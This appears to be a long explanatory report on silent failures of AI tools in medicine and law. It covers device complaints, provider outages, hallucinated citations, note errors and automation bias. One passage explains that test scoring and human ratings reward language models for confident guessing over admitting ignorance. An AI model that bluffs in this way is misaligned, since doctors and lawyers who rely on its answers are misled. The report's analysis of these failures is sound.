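TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

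If so, these were silent failures. Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing in Texas. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury.

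The reports cannot settle the dispute. Nobody has confirmed them, some may be missing, and the FDA does not design them to establish causes. The totals also do not account for how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, so wider use could explain part of the rise. Acclarent has said that the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and plans a path between two points, whereas most of the complaints concern the position of instruments. The update could have disturbed both functions, but showing that would require examining the software. The twelvefold rise is weak evidence that AI caused the injuries, but it is a good reason to do so and to compare injury rates per operation before and after the update.

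Reuters also cites a study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, which linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Forty-three per cent of these recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

### A model that changes under the same name

Tools that draft clinical notes or answer legal questions often send their text to a language model on another company's servers. The hospital or law firm chooses the model by name, but the answer also depends on the provider's servers and on the code that selects each word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025.

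The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. If a user's request went to a wrong server, the system was likely to send follow-up questions there too.

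In late August, a misconfiguration gave high probabilities to words that did not belong, so Thai text could appear in the middle of an English answer. Around the same time, new code exposed a fault in how the software picks the next word. A language model gives each possible word a probability and chooses among the most likely ones, but the software sometimes dropped the most likely word. An earlier patch had hidden this fault, and Anthropic's engineers had removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

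A hospital or law firm would have seen the same model name and no error message. Stray foreign characters might have raised suspicion, but a weaker summary of a patient's history would have looked normal. The risk depended on where the customer bought access. Amazon's Bedrock service had only one of the three faults, misrouting, which peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Testing would not have helped much at first. Suppose a law firm that bought directly from Anthropic ran 100 test questions in mid-August, each with an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server. The chance that none reached one is 0.992^100, or about 45%. If one did, a single weaker answer would be hard to tell from the model's normal variation. By the end of August a test was more likely to reveal the problem, but only if the firm had earlier results for comparison.

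Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. A contract that required notice of harmful changes would not have produced an earlier warning, because Anthropic did not yet know that its changes had done harm.

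Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that fixes were in place. The full explanation followed five days later, six weeks after the first fault began. It gave dates and percentages but did not identify individual requests, so a firm that wanted to correct its August work would have had to recheck all of it.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a comparable problem in spring 2026. The faults lay in three products built around the models, including the programming assistant Claude Code. Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were not affected. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the assistant reasoned by default, and told users so in the product. An update on 26 March had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had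 been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An instruction to write shorter answers, added on 16 April, made the assistant's code worse. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find and fix the problems. A technology executive pointed out to LeadDev that the public explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

In August 2026, some ChatGPT users who had selected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received answers from GPT-5.5-mini, a lighter model. One user posted technical data from a request that showed the switch, and said no notice had appeared (*Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, 2026, a thread on OpenAI's forum). Another wrote that the screen still named the model they had selected (*5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, 2026). A user in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* said OpenAI had acknowledged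 and fixed a fault that moved about 3% of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes. That figure is second-hand, so it is less certain than Anthropic's published numbers.

Some provider faults are easier to see, such as one that cuts a note off mid-sentence and so gives the doctor a reason to check it. On 14 August, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours, according to a copy of the company's status notice in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026).

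### How the faults came to light

| | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed | When those affected could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **QRISK2** | About 7 years | The supplier | From May 2016, through GPs and the press |
| **VA orders** | 4 days | Patients and a technician | Some patients by asking; public report in July 2022 |
| **Form E** | More than 4 years | An adviser checking a client's figures | Correction in December 2015; letters announced in January 2016 |
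| **PATTERN** | Within a year | Reviewers required by law | Public report in January 2021 |
| **Claude, 2025** | Days to weeks | Users | September 2025 |

Users found faults quickly when they knew what to expect. A patient who has been promised a scan notices when no appointment comes, and a programmer who uses the same assistant every day notices when its work gets worse. Patients can't feel the difference between a ten-year heart risk of 9% and one of 11%, which helps to explain why the QRISK2 fault lasted so long. The table leaves out any fault that nobody has found.

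The developers' own checks have a mixed record. TPP identified its mapping errors, but only after seven years, and Anthropic's tests missed faults that its customers had already experienced. An audit that did not depend on prisoners' complaints found PATTERN's errors. Litigation is slower and may keep the evidence from other users. In one of the TruDi cases, a court order prevents the public from seeing the surgeon's records.

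## False and missing content in clinical notes and legal research

The 2025 faults in Claude made its answers worse than its developer intended. Language models also produce false statements without such faults, because of how developers build and train them. Doctors and lawyers use these models to read and write less, so they may not check the source that would show the mistake.

### How a language model produces false text

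A language model picks each next word from the most likely ones. More exactly, it works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂|w₁) × … × P(wₙ|w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This formula does not measure whether the text is true. True statements often have a high probability because people write them often, but a false statement can also have a high probability if it resembles what people write.

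Court citations are easy for a language model to imitate because they have a fixed form, with two names, a volume, a series, a page and a year. The model's training data contains that form many times but may contain the page number of a particular case only once. In 2023 lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing seven cases that did not exist. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, describes one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Its citation led to a different case, and the brief named a real judge as part of the panel that had supposedly decided it.

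In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such inventions as classification errors. A model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will produce some false ones. It cannot infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers predict that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

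Developers could then train the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, the average would be p − 3(1 − p), and guessing would raise the expected score only if p were above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty in their scoring.

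Training on human ratings can also make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

It is less clear how far developers can reduce the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will produce false output on some possible inputs, though this does not rule out a model that is wrong very rarely. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that, in a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, the newer ones almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis was not peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, also warned that invented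 references in scientific papers had increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### The limits of retrieval

Developers of most legal research tools try to keep the model from inventing content by giving it real documents to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database for material related to the question and adds the best passages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to those passages.

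Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the model can copy names and citations from the retrieved passages. But the search may return a case from the wrong state, or miss a later decision that overruled it. The model can also misread the right document. Judges often summarise the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and the model may present that argument as the court's decision. The model writes one token at a time, so it can also put quotation marks around a sentence that appears nowhere in the document.

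A note-writing tool has a simpler task in one respect, because everything it should use is in the recording of the visit or the patient's record, and it doesn't need to search a library. But it must omit some of that material, and a doctor can't tell from reading the note what was left out.

### Fabrication, misgrounding and omission

These errors differ in what a reader has to do to find them. The examples in the table are invented.

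| | In a clinical note | In a legal answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | An examination that the doctor never carried out | A case that does not exist | Look for the event or case |
| **Misgrounding** | "Stopped taking aspirin", from a visit where the patient only asked about stopping | A real case cited for the opposite of what the court decided | Read the source and compare |
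| **Omission** | No mention of chest pain that the patient described | No mention of a later decision that changed the law | Go through the whole source, or already know what is missing |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because there is no sentence to check. A lawyer who looks up every case cited in an answer still won't find a relevant case that the answer left out.

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point, an error known as misgrounding, will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking citations. It may also survive a skim because the case concerns a related area of law. A false quotation from a real case is somewhat easier to catch, since a lawyer can search the decision for the words. Elrod writes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations and false statements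 of law attributed to real cases.

In law, fabrication is the easiest error to expose because lawyers can search public collections of cases. Medicine has no such collection of what patients said. The doctor who saw the patient may remember the visit, but a colleague who reads the note a month later has only the note. If nobody kept the recording, an invented symptom may be as hard to detect as a missing one.

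### Invented passages in Whisper transcripts

Many note-writing tools transcribe a recorded conversation and then turn the transcript into a note. The transcript can already contain invented text, as *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed for OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper.

Researchers ran the speech-to-text model Whisper in 2023 on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. They judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about a person. In one recording, the speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a knife and several killings.

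Whisper invented text more often in recordings with longer pauses. It predicts each piece of text from the sound and from the text it has already produced. During a silence there is little sound to use, so it can continue with words that merely fit the previous ones. People who speak slowly or with difficulty therefore face a greater risk of invented text in their transcripts.

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based transcription tool from the company Nabla (*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*). Nabla had adapted the tool to medical language, so we can't infer from the 1% rate for Whisper how often Nabla's tool invented text. Nabla also erased the original audio, for what it called data safety reasons.

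Deleting recordings keeps millions of private conversations from being exposed if someone breaks into the system, but it also removes the only complete record for checking the transcript. A hospital could reduce both risks by keeping all recordings for a few days and a small random sample for longer, with patients' consent.

### Errors in visit notes and discharge summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured false and missing content in 450 notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of consultations. They tried different instructions and ways of dividing up the task. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. They classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

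| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False content** | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| **Omissions** | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences, so the rate per note is much higher. There were 84 major false statements, or roughly one for every five notes, and 286 major omissions, or nearly two for every three notes. Omissions are the hardest type of error to notice, and they were also the most common, even when only major errors are counted.

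These figures include results from versions with poor instructions, which the researchers tested for comparison, so they are not the error rate of a product. The best versions made far fewer major errors. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes a note-writing tool. The results still show that a developer can greatly change the error rate by changing the instructions, while the notes look much the same to the doctor who signs them.

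Discharge summaries are harder to write because the model has to condense several days of records. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared a doctor's summary with a language model's for each of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Doctors reviewed both without knowing which was which.

The reviewers rated the model's and the doctors' summaries about equal in overall quality. They found the model's more concise and coherent but less complete. The model's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, counting inaccuracies, omissions and inventions, compared with 1.82 in the doctors'. Both averaged below 1 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, but the model's average was more than twice the doctors'.

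The comparison with doctors matters because a hospital that rejects an AI tool will still have errors in its notes. But the reviewers had been asked to look for mistakes and had time to do it. A doctor reading a summary at the end of a shift works under quite different conditions, and a summary can be coherent even when something is missing. Neither study followed patients to see whether the errors led to harm.

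### Tests of legal research tools

Before 2024, legal publishers advertised research tools that would avoid invented citations. Charlotin, a French legal scholar, has since tracked these claims. He found that most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

In the best-known independent test, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and some asked for simple facts about a case. Others, such as one about an imaginary Judge Wilgarten, contained a false premise to test whether the tool would correct it.

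The researchers scored each answer on whether it was correct and whether the sources it cited supported its claims. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. A refusal, or a correct answer without a proper source, counted as incomplete.

By this standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, Westlaw's tool in 33% and GPT-4 in 43%. Retrieval reduced hallucination but still left it common. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and supported answers to 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about a fifth, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Incomplete answers also give a tool fewer chances to be wrong, so its similar hallucination rate does not show that it is as reliable as Lexis+ AI.

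With 202 questions, chance alone could move the 17% by about 5 percentage points in either direction and the 33% by about 6, so the gap between them is too large to be due to chance. The rates themselves are a less certain guide to daily practice, because the researchers chose many of the questions to be difficult. Their scoring also did little to measure omissions, since an answer could count as accurate and well supported even if it left out an important case on the other side.

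The publishers have changed their products since these tests in 2024, so the rates describe older versions. The *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared the legal tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. These results suggest that the tools have improved and that lawyers are not a perfect standard either. But the report did not include the products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and it scored answers differently, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared to measure the improvement.

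### A database of court decisions

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began collecting court decisions about false content from AI. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on such content. He generally leaves out cases with only an allegation, with some exceptions, and doesn't try to cover every false citation. In many entries, the only outcome listed is a warning.

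The collection held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By April 2026 it held more than 1,300, including 800 from US courts, according to Heise's *AI hallucinations in court*. Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 in May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November.

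A running total can only go up, so it doesn't show that new cases have recently declined. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, or about two a day, compared with four a day in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't regard false citations as a major problem.

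Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, because the most recent quarters are the most likely to be incomplete. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, noted a total of 2,184 on the database's page on 12 October. The total rose by 150 in the next six weeks, but only 117 entries were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be older decisions that he had not found before.

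People without a lawyer account for most of the entries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 60% of the US cases as of June to people representing themselves and 40% to lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers has grown quickly. Vaquill AI counted 14 in the US for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. His list also includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it cannot show which group makes more mistakes.

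In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices in those cases, 90% were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Small firms dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't prove that they are more careless. Their lawyers may also have fewer colleagues to check a brief before filing it.

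Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified the AI tool used. ChatGPT was named in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. A law firm that bans ChatGPT and buys a specialist product will therefore avoid only some of these errors.

### A specialist product in *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's opinion in the federal appeal *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how a product made for lawyers can lead to this kind of failure. John Farris was appealing his sentence for drug offences, and the court had appointed Steven Howe to represent him.

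A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, and had it draft the main brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief. Every authority in question was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources Howe cited for them. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so it was unlikely that someone had mixed up two cases.

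The briefs also misstated two decisions. Howe cited *United States v. Washington* as having reversed a sentence increase for a leading role in a crime, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had removed such an increase, but only because of how the lower court had counted the participants. The defendant had admitted that he was a director and supervisor.

Both misstatements helped Howe's client. Elrod found a similar error in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where the lawyer claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had upheld. This was among 16 invented quotations and five other misrepresentations. A model asked to argue for one side may produce false precedents that favor that side. Two cases cannot prove this, but it would make such errors particularly dangerous, because lawyers have less reason to question a case that supports them.

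The Sixth Circuit relied on Howe's admission that the false quotations came from AI and that he had not checked them properly. It did not test CoCounsel itself. The judges first became suspicious because the file containing his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". If Howe had renamed it, they might still have found the errors when they read the cases, but they would have had less reason to look. The court removed him from the appeal, and his client, Farris, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

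Other specialist services also appear in Charlotin's list. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist, and the court accepted that the error came from reliance on Bloomberg Law.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges and their staff use the same tools. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who had never been parties to the case, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). It also contained invented passages of legislation and cited an appeal decision that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), by the law firm Dechert.

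According to Dechert, Wingate's court admitted that one of its clerks had relied on generative AI and that the court should not have issued the draft. It called the errors "clerical" and maintained that they had not affected its legal reasoning. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and on 22 October 2026 it cancelled the later injunction against the law and sent the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). An Oklahoma state judge has also admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two citations to nonexistent cases.

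An error in a judge's order is more serious than the same error in a brief. The opposing side wants to find mistakes in a brief, and a judge decides whether to believe it. An order takes effect at once, the losing side may have to appeal to get the error corrected, and other lawyers can cite the order.

Legal databases can spread the error. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented *Varghese* case to his decision as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text, with links to other invented cases. According to the UNC Law Library, the publishers removed the text within days and now attach notices to decisions that discuss false citations. Westlaw states in its notice that the citations "are not attributable to the Court", which is right when a judge quotes a lawyer's brief but would be wrong for an order like Wingate's.

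### Why caught cases are not an error rate

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio uses Charlotin's count to estimate how often AI goes wrong. It compares more than 955 known US cases with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and arrives at about one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the true figure is almost certainly higher because some errors escape notice.

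The calculation has a further problem, because most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI at all. The number of caught cases depends on four quantities:

Caught cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a false statement × chance that someone notices and a court writes about it

Only the third is an error rate. A change in the count doesn't by itself show what caused it. The count goes up if more lawyers start to use AI or if judges check citations more carefully, even if the tools are no worse. It may fall because the tools improve or because judges grow tired of writing about a familiar problem.

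Even the number of court decisions is uncertain. In early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached its notice to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. All three collections include only cases in which a court discussed the problem in writing. If an opponent spots a false citation and the lawyer withdraws the brief, the court may never issue a decision about it.

The errors in the database are also skewed by type. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Omissions do not appear in this breakdown.

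Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers file 1,000 invented citations and 2,000 misread cases, and that courts catch half of the invented citations but only a tenth of the misread cases. Courts would then catch 500 invented citations and 200 misread cases, so invented citations would make up 71% of the caught errors but only a third of all errors. If tools then stopped inventing citations but kept misreading cases, the number of caught errors would drop from 700 to 200, even though two-thirds of all the errors remained.

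Something like this may already be happening. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, October 2026) reported the decline in cases along with a scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. The decline is good evidence that courts are finding fewer invented cases, but weak evidence that filings contain fewer errors.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking everything in a large collection instead of waiting for complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that almost 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. But this method finds only references that do not exist. To measure misgrounding in court filings, researchers would have to read every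 case cited in a random sample of filings. To measure omissions, they would also have to research the law from scratch.

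## Why human review misses these failures

Hospitals and law firms that adopt AI tools usually count on a professional to check the output. The case for this rests on three premises:

1. A qualified person checks every output.
2. That person can recognise an error.
3. That person has the time and a reason to look for one.

If all three conditions hold, somebody catches a silent failure before it does harm. The law may require doctors and lawyers to check AI output, but only evidence about how people behave can show whether checking works.

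### Whether anyone checks

*From authoring to editing*, a paper on teaching trainee doctors to use AI note-writing tools, points out that published evidence does not show that doctors review the notes or that they are good at it. Most studies measure how much time the tools save.

Checking uses up some of that time. According to *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

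Reviewers can also spend time on a document without checking the part that matters. Howe, the lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, worked on his AI-drafted brief for six hours without properly checking its quotations. Even a warning may not prevent further errors. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After being told that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

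### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

People who do look at an output may still accept it when it is wrong because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute it to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about.

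*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results of the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

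| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced readers** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced readers** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced readers** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares readers' results with wrong and correct suggestions. The correct suggestions may have helped them, so the table doesn't show how they would have done alone.

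*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, which each reader examined once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

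The inexperienced readers could therefore recognise many of these features as harmless, but the AI's output led them to change their minds. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to this effect, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

### Physicians given faulty advice

Language models usually explain their advice in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

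In one trial, physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the scores are averages over all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. All the physicians had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that training didn't fully protect them from the errors.

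Citations are supposed to let users catch such errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and shows its sources. Forty-six physicians, most of them fully trained, first answered each question alone. They then read CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer.

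Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of them the physician gave up the right answer. Most of these reversals came when a source seemed to support CORA:

| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Gave up the right answer | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
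| **At least one source seemed to support CORA** | 15 | 8 |
| **No source seemed to support CORA** | 2 | 23 |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. Still, these physicians had looked at the sources, as a cautious user should, and some became more confident in a wrong answer.

Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not protect them from its biased answers, though the estimates are very imprecise.

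### Errors left in legal work

The best comparable evidence in law comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan. According to LawNext (2025), the students completed six realistic assignments, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves real documents. Both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments, but the evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed.

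The researchers then counted the hallucinations in the finished work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes them as finding 11 in assignments done with o1-preview, 3 in those done with Vincent AI and 4 in those done without AI. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to prove that Vincent AI hallucinates less than people do, although vLex, which makes the tool, presents it as proof. Even a gap of 11 to 4 would arise by chance about one time in eight, assuming equal amounts of work and independent errors.

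These counts include only the errors the students left in, not the ones they removed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them.

The researchers also noticed that students who used AI wrote more smoothly and made few typing errors. A supervising lawyer who takes sloppy prose as a sign of careless research loses that clue. Advocate Magazine similarly argues that the proofreading skills lawyers have practised for years are poorly suited to finding AI errors.

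Haste may make human review worse. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, from Midwest Frontier AI, describes another randomised trial at Minnesota, in which about 100 students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos got slightly worse. Every student had the same time limit, so the result can't separate the effect of haste from that of the AI. The researchers still advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or under an artificially tight deadline.

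### Missing content

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from the draft containing the fabrication. Five removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

For the six cases with omissions, the researchers also looked at the notes physicians wrote without the tool. The physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this to mean that the missing details were not critical to safety. That may be right, but it also suggests that review will not restore such details, because a physician who would leave something out is unlikely to notice that the draft lacks it.

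Checking notes for omissions against the recordings takes five hours for 20 visits of 15 minutes each, if the reviewer listens at normal speed. A hospital could therefore check only a sample of notes, and only while it still has the audio.

### Alert fatigue

People can also trust a tool too little. Alert fatigue sets in when staff have answered so many false alarms that they respond more slowly or stop responding. At the Michigan rates for the second sepsis model, a nurse who answers every alert finds about seven false alarms for each true one. If she starts dismissing alerts and dismisses a true one, the patient is no better off than if the model had missed the sepsis.

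Alert fatigue limits how much adding more warnings can help with silent failure. If a legal research tool marked half of its answers as doubtful and most of those were fine, lawyers would soon have good reason to ignore the marks.

### How many errors escape

The share of outputs that contain an error and get past the reviewer depends on two quantities:

Escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

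Suppose a tool makes errors in 2% of its outputs and reviewers catch 70% of them. Then 0.6% of outputs contain an error that escapes. Suppose a better tool makes errors in only 0.2% of its outputs, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20%. Then 0.16% escape. For 10,000 outputs, these hypothetical rates give:

| | Errors | Caught | Escaped | Share of errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
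| **Older tool** | 200 | 140 | 60 | 30% |
| **Better tool** | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

The better tool is safer overall because fewer errors get through. Even if nobody checked its output, only 20 errors would escape. But a lower error rate does not guarantee that fewer errors escape. If the error rate had fallen only to 1% and the catch rate to 20%, 80 errors would have escaped instead of 60. Much heavier use can also cancel the gain. At four times the volume, the better tool lets through 64 errors.

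As with the count of court decisions, counting only caught errors would exaggerate the improvement. Caught errors fall by 97%, from 140 to 4, but escaped errors fall by only 73%.

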